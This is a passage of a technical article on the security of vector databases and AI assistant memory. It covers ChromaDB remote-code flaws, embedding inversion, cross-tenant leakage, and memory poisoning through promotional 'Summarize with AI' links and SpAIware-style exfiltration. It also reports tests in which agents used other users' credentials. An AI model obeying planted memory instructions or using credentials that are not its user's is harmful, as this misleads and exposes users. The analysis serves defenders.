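| --- | --- | --- |
| Client can't switch on remote code | Neither problem arises | A stranger can waste the server's time and disk space, but can't use this option to run code |
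| Client can switch on remote code | A user with the right permission can run code on the server | Anyone who can reach the server can run code on it |

ChromaDB also has the problem in the lower left cell. HiddenLayer's *Post-Authentication RCE via update_collection* (2026), published in June, covers requests that change an existing collection. The server checks credentials before handling these requests, but it still loads the model the client chooses, so any user with permission to update a collection can take over the server. This second flaw, CVE-2026-45833, has existed since version 0.4.17, and the first since version 1.0.0.

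Moving the credentials check therefore only partly fixes the flaw. Tonglet proposes both moving it and removing the loading options from clients' requests. Both changes must also cover the older version of ChromaDB's programming interface, which has the same flaw and which operators can't turn off. Lammerts suggests a narrower second step, blocking five specific options. That would stop the published attack, but the list can go out of date whenever the model-loading software adds an option. Allowing only a short list of models approved by the operator would be safer.

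Lammerts also describes a variant that would still work if the order of checks were corrected. An attacker with an account changes the embedding function stored with a collection. ChromaDB's client software trusts the setting it receives from the server, so when a colleague next uses the collection to embed text, their own computer loads the attacker's model. This is also poisoning, but the attacker plants a setting, and no language model has to read it.

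### What the attacker reaches

The attacker's program runs with the same rights as the database server. According to Tonglet, it can read all the data on disk, API keys (the passwords that programs use with other services) and any other secrets available to the process. Lammerts adds that in a typical RAG system these secrets include the keys for paid embedding services and for the cloud storage that holds the collections.

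Once an attacker controls the ChromaDB server, its permissions offer no protection, because the server enforces them. Even without taking over the server, any logged-in user could read or change any tenant's data, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-45830* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software.

The stolen keys still work after the operator rebuilds the server, so the operator has to replace every key the process could read, including those for services unrelated to the database.

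### Which servers are vulnerable

ChromaDB has two servers, one written in Python and one in Rust, and only the Python server has the flaw. The standard `chroma run` command starts the Rust server, and ChromaDB's ready-made Docker images have used it since version 1.0.0. Lammerts reports that the Python server is still common among people who host the database themselves. The attack also requires two optional model-loading packages, which most such installations have.

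HiddenLayer used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to find exposed ChromaDB servers, and 73% of them ran version 1.0.0 or later. SecurityWeek's *Unpatched ChromaDB Vulnerability Can Lead to Server Takeover* described roughly 73% of internet-accessible deployments as affected, but the scan covered only version numbers, not which of the two servers each machine ran or whether the optional packages were installed. The Rust server became the default in the same release that introduced the flaw, so the share that an attacker could take over is probably well below 73%.

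The scan also misses databases inside company networks, which don't show up on Shodan but may be reachable by an attacker who has already compromised an employee's laptop. The 27% on older versions aren't necessarily safe, since many of those versions have the flaw that requires a login.

Version numbers can also overstate the risk when a product includes ChromaDB as a component. Red Hat says in its entry for a related flaw, *CVE-2026-45832*, that its AI products contain a vulnerable version but don't run the Python server by default. A scanner that looks only for the package would still flag them.

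### Disclosure without a patch

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| November 2025 | An independent researcher, Azraelxuemo, reports the flaw to Chroma, by their own account |
| 17 February 2026 | HiddenLayer makes its first report |
| 24 February to 16 April | HiddenLayer tries three more times, including through an industry security group and social media |
| 5 May | Chroma releases version 1.5.9 |
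| 18 May | HiddenLayer publishes the flaw |
| 12 June | HiddenLayer publishes the variant that requires a login |

Lammerts, however, writes that HiddenLayer reported the flaw on 28 November 2025 and that Chroma acknowledged it in December. HiddenLayer's own chronology starts in February and lists no reply from Chroma. Lammerts may have credited HiddenLayer with Azraelxuemo's report, which SecurityWeek also dates to November. On either account, Chroma had at least three months' notice.

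Version 1.5.9 does not fix the flaw. Orca Security advised users to upgrade to it while conceding that nobody had confirmed the fix, but Lammerts carried out the attack on that version, and GitLab lists it as affected. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3814* (2026), the September entry for the variant that requires a login, lists no fixed version. In late October, 1.5.9 was still the newest release on Snyk's *chromadb* page, which listed two critical and three high-severity flaws in it and noted no recent activity on proposed code changes. By mid-November, Chroma had announced in a banner on its *Open-source search infrastructure for AI* page that it was joining Replit, which makes software for building applications. It isn't clear who will now be responsible for a patch.

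Orca Security knew of no confirmed attacks when it wrote about the flaw, and none seem to have been confirmed since. That is only mildly reassuring, because a successful attack leaves little trace in the request log. Lammerts suggests looking elsewhere for better evidence, such as connections from the database server to Hugging Face that the operator's own software didn't start, or unfamiliar folders where the server keeps downloaded model code.

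### Open ports on other vector databases

Milvus, another open-source vector database, had a simpler problem in 2026. According to its developers' advisory for CVE-2026-26190, Milvus by default opened a second port, 9091, for monitoring and management. This port also accepted the database's ordinary commands without a login, including commands that change data and user credentials. A debugging function on the same port required a token, but derived it from a configuration setting with a publicly known default value. An operator could have set a strong password on the main port and still left the database exposed through port 9091. Unlike Chroma's developers, the Milvus developers released fixes, in versions 2.5.27 and 2.6.10.

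Some vector databases require no password. In 2024 the security company Legit Security searched the internet for them and found about 30 servers that let anyone read corporate or private data, including company emails and customers' personal details. That count is two years old and covers only servers with recognisably sensitive content, so it doesn't show how many are exposed today.

### What the vectors disclose without the text

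Someone who copies the whole database can read the text stored beside the vectors. Getting at the text is harder for someone who steals only the vectors. This could happen if a company encrypts its documents but leaves the index unencrypted because it looks like meaningless numbers, or if it sends only embeddings to an outside search provider.

A thief who knows which embedding model the company used can start by testing guesses, for example by embedding "The company plans to close the Leeds office" and checking whether any stolen vector is unusually close to it. This needs no special tools, but it can only confirm what the thief already suspects.

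Embedding inversion reconstructs text that the attacker hasn't guessed. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, introduced the method that most later work builds on. Let e be the stolen embedding and φ the embedding model. A trained language model writes a first guess x₀ from e alone, then improves it repeatedly:

xₜ₊₁ ~ p(x | e, xₜ, φ(xₜ))

At each step, the attacker embeds the current guess xₜ and gives the language model the stolen embedding, the guess and the guess's embedding. The difference between the two embeddings helps the model correct the wording. The model learns to do this from a large set of texts whose embeddings the attacker has computed.

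The method exactly recovered 92% of 32-token texts, which are about two sentences long. From short clinical notes, it recovered 89% of patients' full names but only 26% of the notes word for word. Exact recovery drops sharply with length, to 8% for passages of up to 128 tokens embedded with one of OpenAI's models. Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the work in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* and also found the method sensitive to length, though it could reconstruct even password-like strings with no clear meaning.

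A default OpenAI chunk has up to 800 tokens, 25 times as many as the texts that produced the 92% figure, so a thief is unlikely to recover a typical chunk word for word. But even a poor reconstruction can contain names and the general subject. Stores of saved facts are more exposed than document collections because a saved fact is often a single sentence.

The 2023 attack also requires the attacker to run the embedding model on texts of their choice. Two papers from 2025 relax this requirement. *ALGEN*, by Chen, Xu and Bjerva, converts the stolen vectors into the format of a model the attacker does have, using a few texts that the attacker can match to their stolen vectors. One matched pair gives partial results, and about 1,000 are enough for the method's best performance. An attacker could collect pairs by adding their own documents to the store before stealing its vectors.

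*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, by Jha, Zhang and colleagues, describes a way to translate vectors from one embedding model to another without matching pairs. Different models arrange meanings in similar ways, so a program can learn the translation from the overall shape of each set of vectors, much as someone could line up two unlabelled maps of the same coastline. For some pairs of models, text reconstructed from the translated vectors disclosed information about as many as 80% of the documents. The reconstructed text conveys the gist more than the wording. The method needs a large sample of vectors, but someone who stole a whole database would have one. Keeping the name of the embedding model secret is therefore weak protection.

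### Noise and encryption

One defence adds a small random amount to every number in an embedding before storing it. The system stores d + λε instead of the original embedding d, where each entry of ε is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and λ sets the amount of noise.

Search can tolerate more of this than inversion can. Suppose that q and d have length 1 and contain 768 numbers each. The dot product with the noisy vector is

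q · (d + λε) = q · d + λ(q · ε)

Since q has length 1, q · ε is typically about 1 in size, so the noise changes the score by only about λ. But it moves the stored vector by about λ√768, or 28λ. At λ = 0.01, scores shift by about 0.01 while the vector moves by 0.28, more than a quarter of its length. In the VPN example, the genuine chunk at 0.98 would stay well ahead of the password rules at 0.60, but could swap ranks with the planted chunk at 0.99.

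Morris and colleagues measured this trade-off. At a noise level of λ = 0.01, search quality fell by about 2%, while a standard score for the similarity between reconstructed and original text fell to 13% of its earlier value. More noise also seriously damaged search. The inversion model in these tests had never seen noisy vectors, and an attacker who trains on them might do better. Adding fresh noise at each reload would be a mistake, because a thief with several copies of the same vector could average much of it away. Seputis and colleagues found that storing each number less precisely also hinders inversion and is simpler to apply. However, none of the defences tested against ALGEN stopped it.

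Encryption reduces search quality less, but how much it protects depends on where the key is kept. Encrypting the disk leaves search results unchanged and protects the vectors if someone steals a drive or a backup. It does not protect against the ChromaDB attack, because a running server has to decrypt the vectors to compare them.

Another approach is to scramble all the vectors with a secret rotation A before sending them to the database. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so (Aq) · (Ad) = q · d and every search returns the same results as before. However, if the vectors have 768 numbers, an attacker who can match 768 linearly independent originals to their scrambled versions can calculate A exactly. The translation method of Jha and colleagues suggests that an attacker might even manage without any matches, using only the preserved shape of the collection. Homomorphic encryption avoids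 this weakness by letting a server compute similarity scores without decrypting anything, and it can keep the ranking nearly intact. But it makes search much slower, which is hard to accept when a large collection must be searched within a second.

### Running the database safely

ChromaDB's Python server runs the attacker's code before refusing a request sent without a password. A test that only checks for the refusal could therefore miss the flaw. A better test also checks whether the server did anything first, such as contacting an outside address, and repeats the request on every open port.

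The simplest remedy for ChromaDB users is to switch to the Rust server. Those who have to keep the Python server can put a proxy in front of it that checks credentials before forwarding requests, as Lammerts recommends, and allow connections only from machines that need them. Neither measure stops a legitimate user from exploiting the flaw that requires a login. Blocking the server's access to Hugging Face makes that harder, but an attacker who can place files on the server can still point it to a local model.

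Clients need to choose a collection's name and contents, and perhaps one of several embedding models the operator has already installed. They don't need to supply a download address or decide whether the server runs unfamiliar code. The operator should treat any change to a collection's embedding function as a software change and record who made it.

Vectors should get the same protection as the text they came from, unless tests on the operator's own data show that little of the text can be recovered. They can easily end up with less. Chroma estimates that 1 GB of text produces 15 GB of vectors, and its hosted service keeps them in cheap cloud storage along with the indexes. Anyone with the credentials for that storage can copy the vectors without going through the database's login, so access rules for the storage need to be at least as strict as those for the database. The same applies to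 backups and developers' test copies.

Backups also affect how well an operator can recover from a takeover. The most recent one may already contain planted passages or an altered embedding function, so the operator needs one made before the break-in, and the date of the break-in may be hard to establish. If no backup is clearly old enough, it is safer to rebuild the database from the original documents. Recomputing the embeddings costs money, but it removes any planted pairing of text and vector, as long as the documents are clean.

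## One index shared by several customers: leakage between tenants

A vector database with no security flaws can still return one customer's documents to another. Running separate software for every customer is expensive, so many operators keep several customers' text in one index. Top-k retrieval returns the chunks closest to the question, regardless of who may read them.

Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this the relevance-authorization gap. They define a secure search as one that returns only

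{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

Principal-scoped retrieval returns a document from the shared collection only if its relevance to the query scores above a threshold and the access policy permits the user to read it. An ordinary vector search checks only relevance, so it does not meet this requirement.

Suppose the firm that hosts the IT handbook also serves a rival company, whose VPN page has the embedding (2, 1, 0). That page matches the question "How do I reset my VPN password?" exactly, so it ranks first, and the rival's internal server addresses end up in the prompt.

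The gap also makes poisoning easier, because the attacker wouldn't need to edit a wiki or break into a server. A customer could upload false passages to their own folder, which they are allowed to do, and another customer's agent would retrieve them.

### How often an unfiltered search leaks

Arceo and Narsing built a small test with three invented tenants (finance, engineering and legal), each with 100 documents on partly overlapping topics. They sent 300 probes in which a user from one tenant asked for another's documents. Without a permission check, 98% to 100% of the probes returned at least one chunk that the user had no right to read, compared with none when the check was in place.

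The high figure is almost inevitable, because a finance user who asks for engineering documents will get them unless something blocks them. Everyday questions probably cause leaks less often. In a separate test with artificial embeddings, where different tenants' documents had a similarity of about 0.95, an unfiltered search leaked on 52% of queries. The rate in a real system would depend on how similar the tenants' documents are.

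The researchers also sent 90 probes containing prompt injections, such as claims to be an administrator or requests for a debugging mode. Without the permission check, 62% to 80% of these retrieved another tenant's data, a smaller share than for the plain requests. The injected wording doesn't seem to have helped, since the search was already returning whatever was relevant. With the check, all 90 failed, because the model can't disclose a chunk that never reached its prompt, however the request is worded.

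The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search. Confirming the user's identity took about 14 milliseconds, finding the tenant's store took 5, and evaluating the policy took less than one. A model reached through an outside service took three to seven seconds to answer, so users wouldn't notice the delay.

Where the check runs matters more than its speed, because a user who controls the client can alter the client to skip the check. In these tests, the check blocked every probe whether the client or the server managed the agent's tool calls. Moving the whole loop of model and tool calls to the server prevents this bypass, but it added about three seconds per request and roughly halved the number of requests the server handled per second at high load.

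The zero leakage rate rests on four assumptions:

- The login system assigns each user to the right tenant.
- Every document gets the correct owner label when the system loads it, and the label never changes.
- The model may disclose anything in its context, so the check has to come before the system assembles the prompt.
- The database applies the filters it receives faithfully.

The assumptions about labels and filters seem the most likely to fail in practice. If someone in finance saves the payroll file in engineering's folder, the loader labels it as engineering's and every later check lets engineers read it. One of the flaws in the ChromaDB database let any logged-in user read any tenant's data. An operator can test the filters by giving each tenant a document with a unique phrase and regularly searching for that phrase from the other tenants' accounts, but this test would not detect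 mislabeled documents like the payroll file.

### Filtering before or after the search

A system can check permissions after the search has ranked every chunk, or it can search only the permitted chunks. Both methods keep other tenants' text out of the prompt, but they can lead to very different answers.

Take an index shared by 20 tenants with equal amounts of text, and a search with k = 10. Filtering afterwards means finding the ten closest chunks in the whole index and dropping those that belong to someone else. If relevance is independent of the tenant, each result has a 1 in 20 chance of being the user's own. The expected number left is

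10 × 1/20 = 0.5

and about 60% of searches (0.95¹⁰) leave nothing at all. To expect ten permitted results, the system has to fetch 10 ÷ 1/20 = 200 candidates. Even then it comes up short in about 45% of searches, because 200 candidates contain ten permitted ones only on average. Getting at least ten in 95% of searches takes a little over 300.

Relevance usually depends on the tenant, because people mostly ask about their own company's affairs, so their own documents rank higher. The example is more realistic for tenants in the same line of work, such as 20 dental practices with similar booking policies.

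Filtering after the search works much worse for small tenants. Arceo and Narsing tested it with k = 5 and 25 candidates. Recall, the share of the correct results that the search finds, was 100% in a store of 100 chunks, but fell to 10% at 1,000 chunks, 1% at 10,000 and 0.2% at 50,000. The same arithmetic gives these figures for a tenant that keeps 20 chunks while the store grows. At 1,000 chunks, the 25 candidates would contain on average 25 × 20/1,000 = 0.5 of the tenant's chunks, a tenth of the five it needs. A tenant with a third of the store would have about eight chunks among the 25, whatever the store's size.

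Filtering by tenant after the search has two other weaknesses. A user who asks for ten results and gets three can infer that other tenants hold seven chunks closer to the question than the user's next one. That can be useful information if the question is specific enough, such as one about a rumoured merger. A hostile tenant could also fill its own folder with hundreds of passages close to a question that a competitor's staff often ask. Those passages would take up the whole candidate list, and once the filter removed them, the competitor's agent would find nothing.

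Filtering before the search avoids these problems because the search ranks only the chunks the tenant is allowed to see, but it is hard to do quickly. Comparing a query with every stored vector is slow, so most large systems use an approximate index. A common kind, HNSW, links each vector to similar ones, and a search follows the links towards the query. If 95% of the vectors belong to other tenants, the search either wastes most of its steps on them or, if it avoids them, may find no path to the permitted ones. Some indexes add links so that the permitted vectors stay connected.

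For production, Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that can filter during the search, and they name pgvector, Qdrant and Milvus. But *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) uses pgvector with PostgreSQL's built-in row permissions as its example of filtering after the search. Choosing one of these products therefore doesn't guarantee filtering during the search, and an operator has to test the actual configuration, ideally with the smallest tenant's account.

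The other option is a separate index for each tenant.

| Method | With 20 equal tenants and k = 10 | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter after the search | Needs about 200 candidates to expect ten permitted results | Missing results, especially for small tenants |
| Filter before or during the search | Ranks only the tenant's own chunks | Can be slow if the index wasn't built for it |
| Separate indexes | Searches an index a twentieth of the size | More indexes to run, and a copy of anything that tenants share |

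Separate indexes also make one programming mistake easier to notice. If a developer forgets the tenant filter on a shared index, the search still works and returns plausible results from all 20 tenants. With separate indexes, the equivalent mistake is forgetting to name the index, which makes the search fail with an error.

For agent memory, the evidence also favours restricting the search before it runs. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (2026) compared searching only the relevant namespace (a labelled section of memory) with searching everything, over 3,767 queries. The restricted search had higher recall at every retrieval budget, and it also did better than searching everything and then filtering the results. Both these gains and the permission check depend on correct namespace labels.

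### Indexes built around permissions

Twenty customers with no documents in common can each have a separate index without storing anything twice. Separate indexes duplicate data when tenants share documents, which is common within a single company, where many departments can read the same handbook.

Suppose 20 departments have 500 private documents each and share another 1,000. The company has 11,000 documents, but if each department's index included its own copy of the shared documents, the 20 indexes would hold 20 × 1,500 = 30,000, or 2.7 times as many. Putting the shared documents in a 21st index removes the duplication, and each search then covers two indexes instead of one.

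Companies usually grant access through roles, such as "HR" or "engineering manager", and one person may have several. Documents can then have hundreds of different combinations of permitted roles, and if each combination had its own index, some users would have to search dozens of indexes. As a compromise, access-aware indexes store some documents more than once, where this saves the most search time, and keep others in a shared index with a filter.

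HoneyBee, a system by Zhong and colleagues, starts with one index for all documents. It repeatedly splits the largest part by moving some roles' documents into a new one, choosing the moves that save the most time per unit of extra storage, and stops when it reaches a storage limit. All the documents for a given role stay together, so a user with one role needs to search only one part. That part may also contain documents the user can't read, so HoneyBee still filters the results.

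In tests on a million rows of Wikipedia text with simulated permissions for 1,000 users and 100 roles, HoneyBee answered queries up to six times as fast as a single filtered index while using 1.4 times the storage. A dedicated index for every role used up to 27 times the storage of a single index.

VEDA, a newer method described in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026), divides the data more finely. It first sorts documents into blocks, so that exactly the same roles may read every document in a block. It then copies blocks into other groups until it has used up its storage allowance, and merges small groups where that saves time. Copying uses extra storage but adds no forbidden documents to a group, while merging needs none but makes some users search past documents they can't read.

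Han and colleagues measure this waste with an inflation factor, the number of vectors in an index divided by the number that the user may read, rounded up. In the example with 20 tenants, the factor is 20. An HNSW search normally keeps a working list of 5 to 10 times k candidates, which is 50 to 100 for k = 10. To maintain recall with 20 tenants, the list would have to grow to between 1,000 and 2,000 candidates.

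VEDA postpones that extra work by first searching the groups that contain only permitted documents and recording how close the tenth-best result is to the query. It searches a mixed group more deeply only if a quick search suggests that the group could contain a closer result.

In tests on three datasets, VEDA was 8.7 to 42.6 times as fast as HoneyBee with comparable storage limits. A variant, EffVEDA, was nearly as fast and took two to four seconds to plan the layout for a million vectors, compared with 77 to 1,339 seconds for VEDA. These speedups can't be multiplied by HoneyBee's factor of six, since the two papers used different data, permissions and baselines. The tests also favoured partitioning because each query came from a single role. For users who can read most of the collection, Han and colleagues found that a single filtered index is more efficient.

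Small groups need no special index, because below roughly 3,000 vectors, comparing the query with every vector was faster than an HNSW search. Many tenants of a hosted service may have fewer vectors than that, and for them a separate list for each tenant would be both the safest arrangement and the fastest.

### Shared memory without an attacker

Several users of one agent may also share its long-term memory, which can then leak one user's password to another. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) examined this in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, with a memory that pooled 763 past logins from all users. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, the search retrieved another user's credential. This happened without an attacker, because different users' saved logins for the same app resemble each other.

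The agents rarely used another person's credentials when the user's own were also available. In a stress test, the researchers removed the user's credential and presented only someone else's, labeled as the user's record. Seven agents used it in 80% to 94% of runs and changed the other person's account in up to 43%. Some of these runs passed the benchmark's check for a correctly completed task.

Putting the owner's name before or inside the line that held the credential in each entry reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 matched runs. Putting the name at the end of the line helped only some models, as did extra safety instructions. Misuse largely returned when the entry gave the wrong owner's name. With the labels, each model also completed three to five fewer tasks when the memory contained no foreign credentials.

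Owner labels work well against accidental mix-ups, but they don't control access. The credential is still in the prompt, where a prompt injection could get the model to disclose or use it. A permission check before retrieval would keep it out, and the label is a useful backup if the check fails. It's better to keep passwords out of searchable memory and have ordinary software supply the right one after confirming who the user is.

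### Permissions built into the embeddings

All the filters described so far require the database to record which tenant each chunk belongs to. An operator who rents the database from an outside provider may not want the provider to have this information. Several research groups have therefore proposed geometric access control, which changes the embeddings so that an ordinary similarity search finds only permitted chunks.

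Each access policy, for example one per tenant, has a secret transformation that a trusted server applies to the tenant's embeddings and queries before sending them to the database. In one version, each policy p has an anchor aₚ, a unit vector orthogonal to every other policy's anchor. The server rotates an embedding, appends aₚ multiplied by a constant M, and rescales the result to unit length.

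If q and d are the original embeddings of a query and a chunk, both of length 1, their similarity under the same policy becomes

(q · d + M²) / (1 + M²)

For a query and a chunk under different policies, the anchors contribute nothing, and the similarity is

c / (1 + M²)

where c is some number between −1 and 1. The lowest possible score within a policy is (M² − 1)/(1 + M²), and the highest across policies is 1/(1 + M²). Every permitted chunk therefore outranks every forbidden one if M² > 2. With M² = 3, for example, permitted chunks score between 0.5 and 1 and forbidden ones between −0.25 and 0.25.

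*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (Nouyep, Puys and Salva, 2026) tested three published transformations and a combination of two of them on medical texts under nine policies. Without a transformation, every query returned at least one unauthorized chunk, and 86% of all returned chunks were unauthorized. With any of the transformations, no query returned an unauthorized chunk. Recall of permitted chunks rose from 0.28 to 0.44, the same recall as when a filter removed all forbidden documents before the search.

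This result holds only if the tenant has at least as many chunks as the search returns, because the transformation ranks forbidden chunks last but doesn't remove them. If a tenant has six chunks and the search returns ten, the other four come from other tenants. This didn't arise in the experiment, where each policy had 400 documents. An operator could deal with it by also requiring a minimum score, such as 0.4 in the example with M² = 3.

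The provider can tell which vectors belong to the same policy, even though it can't read the policies' names. Nouyep and colleagues ran a standard clustering program on the stored vectors, without any keys or original embeddings, and compared its groups with the true policies. They measured the match with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance. The index was 1.00 for two of the transformations and for the combination, 0.97 to 1.00 for the third transformation, and about 0 for the untransformed vectors.

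Embeddings from one model tend to point in a broadly similar direction. Using a different transformation for each policy turns that common direction a different way, which lets the provider tell the policies' vectors apart. The provider could then estimate how many documents each customer has and notice when one suddenly adds thousands. This is no worse than ordinary filtering, where the provider sees the tenant labels anyway, but hiding those labels is one of the main reasons to choose a geometric method.

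An attacker with 200 to 400 pairs of original and transformed embeddings from the target policy could also undo the transformations, recovering the original embeddings well enough to reproduce 80% of the top-ten search results. The attacker could then try embedding inversion to recover the text. Calculating a secret rotation exactly would take more pairs, but fewer are enough here because real embeddings vary mostly in relatively few directions.

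An attacker with enough pairs could also forge a query that works under someone else's policy. For two of the transformations, this took 500 pairs with 384-dimensional embeddings and 1,200 to 1,800 with 1,024-dimensional ones. The version with anchors was weaker because all policies shared one rotation. An attacker could learn the rotation from about 300 pairs under their own policy, and then needed only one pair from the target policy to find its anchor.

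These attacks work only if the attacker can obtain the target's pairs by colluding with the provider and can send a forged query straight to the database. Nouyep and colleagues suggest changing the keys periodically and having the trusted server authenticate every transformed query, which would block the forged ones. None of the versions they tested is known to be in commercial use.

### Permissions that change

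Whether P(u, d) = permit holds depends on when it is checked. Suppose Priya moves from finance to sales. If every finance chunk carries a list of its permitted readers, the operator has to edit thousands of chunks, and Priya can search them until the job finishes. If each chunk carries only the label "finance" and the system looks up Priya's groups at every search, she loses access at her next search. Even then, a login token issued before the move may list her old groups until it expires.

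Changes to a document are harder to handle. The guarantee in Arceo and Narsing's paper assumes that ownership labels never change, so it doesn't cover a report that finance reclassifies as confidential. The operator has to update every chunk of the report and every copy in an access-aware index. HoneyBee can do this by changing only the parts that hold the affected role's documents, and removing a user changes only the table that directs users to those parts. Han and colleagues point out that removing many vectors from a single HNSW index can cut the links between the rest and force a complete rebuild. This gives operators a reason to leave the vectors in place and rely on the filter.

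Updating the index doesn't affect text that has already left it. If the agent retrieved the report last week, passages from it may still be in the conversation or in the agent's saved notes. Arceo and Narsing warn that text can accumulate in a conversation without further checks. They propose checking permissions again at every turn, though their probes didn't test this. *ClawMMU* (2026) describes a monitor outside the model that rechecks stored content whenever it returns to the context. One fault it looks for is "use-after-revoke", the use of a memory after someone has withdrawn permission for its source. This check needs a record of the source, so it doesn't work for notes saved without one.

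### Agents that search with their own credentials

Even a correct filter can leak documents if it checks the agent's permissions instead of the user's. An agent often has its own account on the company's systems, with access to everything that any of its users might need. If an intern asks the HR assistant about salaries and the assistant searches with its own account, the u in P(u, d) is the assistant, so the policy permits the search. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone gets a program with broader permissions than their own to act for them.

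*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a similar test of a memory shared by several agents within one tenant, using 164 requests for entries outside the requesting agent's scope. When the request named an entry by its ID and used a key valid for the whole tenant, the system returned the entry every time. Such a key is meant to allow this, so an agent shouldn't hold one. Semantic search leaked on 43.9% of the same requests and missed four of 28 entries that it should have returned. None of 80 attempts to cross between whole groups of agents caused a leak, so the weakness lay in the finer divisions within a tenant.

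The remedy is to pass the user's identity with every search and return only what both the user and the agent are allowed to read. The agent's own permissions still matter because a travel assistant doesn't need to search payroll records, even when its user is a finance director who may read them.

Access is harder to control in scheduled jobs, because an agent that summarises the week's documents overnight has no user whose permissions it could apply. If it searches with its own account and saves one summary for everyone, readers may see material from documents they can't open. The operator can run the job separately for each group, which takes more compute, or show the summary only to people who are allowed to read every document used in it.

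## An assistant's saved facts: promotional links that write to memory

A chat assistant's list of saved facts belongs to one user, but other people can get text into it. ChatGPT loads this short list into every new conversation, so a planted entry persists without depending on retrieval, as *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) points out.

Users ask for few of these entries. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from ChatGPT histories donated by 80 people. Only 4% followed an explicit request, and ChatGPT saved the rest without being asked. The true share of requested memories may be somewhat higher. The researchers searched for phrases such as "remember" and "note that", which may have missed requests in other wordings or languages, and most participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain.

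### From a button to a memory

In February 2026, security researchers at Microsoft described how companies try to get themselves onto this list, a practice they named AI Recommendation Poisoning. It works as follows:

1. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button beside an article on its website, or sends a similar link by email.
2. The link leads to an assistant such as Copilot, ChatGPT or Claude, and its address contains a prompt.
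3. When a reader clicks, the assistant opens with the prompt already in the input field and may run it immediately.
4. The prompt asks for a summary of the article, then asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.
5. The reader gets the summary. If the assistant also saves the request, later conversations start with that entry in the context, and it can tilt the answers towards the company.

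Microsoft demonstrated this with an invented website, ProductivityHub. The Decoder's *Some Summarize with AI buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes the resulting memory entry, which appeared under "Interests". The entry included a note that the assistant had summarised an article from the site, but it listed the site as the user's preferred source of productivity advice.

Some companies went further and tried to save whole paragraphs of marketing copy. Several prompts promoted health or finance sites, and one came from a security vendor. Microsoft also warns that an assistant that treats a website as reliable may treat the comments under its articles as reliable too, which would let an outsider exploit a preference the company planted.

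### What Microsoft counted

Over 60 days, the researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind. They came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries.

Ready-made tools probably explain some of this spread. One, a software package called CiteMET, adds the buttons to a website. LLMrefs' *CiteMET grows your LLM traffic with AI share URL buttons* compares AI memory to a mailing list and calls it "brand equity you control". It also advises against prompts that tell the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions, because AI platforms detect them.

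Marketers disagree about the practice. Search Engine Land describes the buttons as shortcuts that let readers summarise a page or save it to their assistant's memory. Search Engine Journal objects that the link includes no notice that it will write to that memory.

Microsoft's study counted attempts but didn't measure how many people clicked, how often an assistant saved the entry or whether anyone received different advice. Its story of a finance chief who signs a multi-year contract because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. Microsoft says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviours that people had reported in Copilot.

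The count could still understate the number of attempts, since it would miss any button that nobody shared by email. But some retellings have exaggerated the finding. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* refers to more than 50 companies and treats the harm as real, neither of which Microsoft's evidence supports.

### SpAIware and the half that OpenAI fixed

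In 2024, before these buttons appeared, the security researcher Johann Rehberger spied on ChatGPT conversations by writing to the assistant's memory from outside. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes the attack.

The victim asked ChatGPT to read a web page or document, and text in it made ChatGPT save an instruction to memory. That instruction applied in every new conversation. It made ChatGPT include in each answer an invisible image from the attacker's server, with the victim's messages in the image's address. When the app fetched the image, it sent the messages to the attacker.

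SpAIware needed both a way to write to memory and a way to send data out. OpenAI treated these as different kinds of problem:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| April 2023 | Rehberger reports that images can leak data |
| December 2023 | OpenAI adds a check on image addresses, but only in the web version |
| May 2024 | Rehberger reports that a web page can plant false memories; OpenAI closes the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern |
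| June 2024 | Rehberger demonstrates the complete attack |
| September 2024 | OpenAI closes the image leak in the macOS app |

After the September fix, a web page could still write to memory, and the image check still let some information through. Rehberger's paper *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an extension of the attack in which the planted memory makes ChatGPT repeatedly contact a server for new instructions, so the attacker can change the task without writing to memory again.

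Later researchers found new ways to combine the two steps. In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, a shared file wrote an instruction into ChatGPT's memory, and ChatGPT then leaked data before answering each question. Tenable's *HackedGPT* lists seven ChatGPT weaknesses, including ways to make an attack persist and to extract private information from users' memories.

A promotional entry is harder to stop than SpAIware because it works without sending data out. Closing the image leak therefore doesn't prevent the entry from making an assistant recommend the wrong accountant.

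### How often planted preferences work

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) report the best measurements in *Hidden in Memory*. They used text in documents to plant false memories about the user, such as a preference for a brand. They compared two methods. The simpler one put the claim in a fake user review, and the other had one language model repeatedly rewrite the text using another's feedback. The table gives results for attacks aimed at the assistant's answers, on models that control their own memory. The last two columns cover later questions related to the planted memory.

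| Model | Saved, fake review | Saved, optimised text | Retrieved later | Used once retrieved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 99.8% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 64.2% | 91% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 88.6% | 90% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.8% | 95.0% | 91% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0% | 96.2% | 95% | 85% |

For GPT-5.5, the use rate is 0.92 × 0.54, or about 50%. Because nearly every write succeeds, the end-to-end rate is also about 50%. Commercial manipulation was among the easiest goals to plant.

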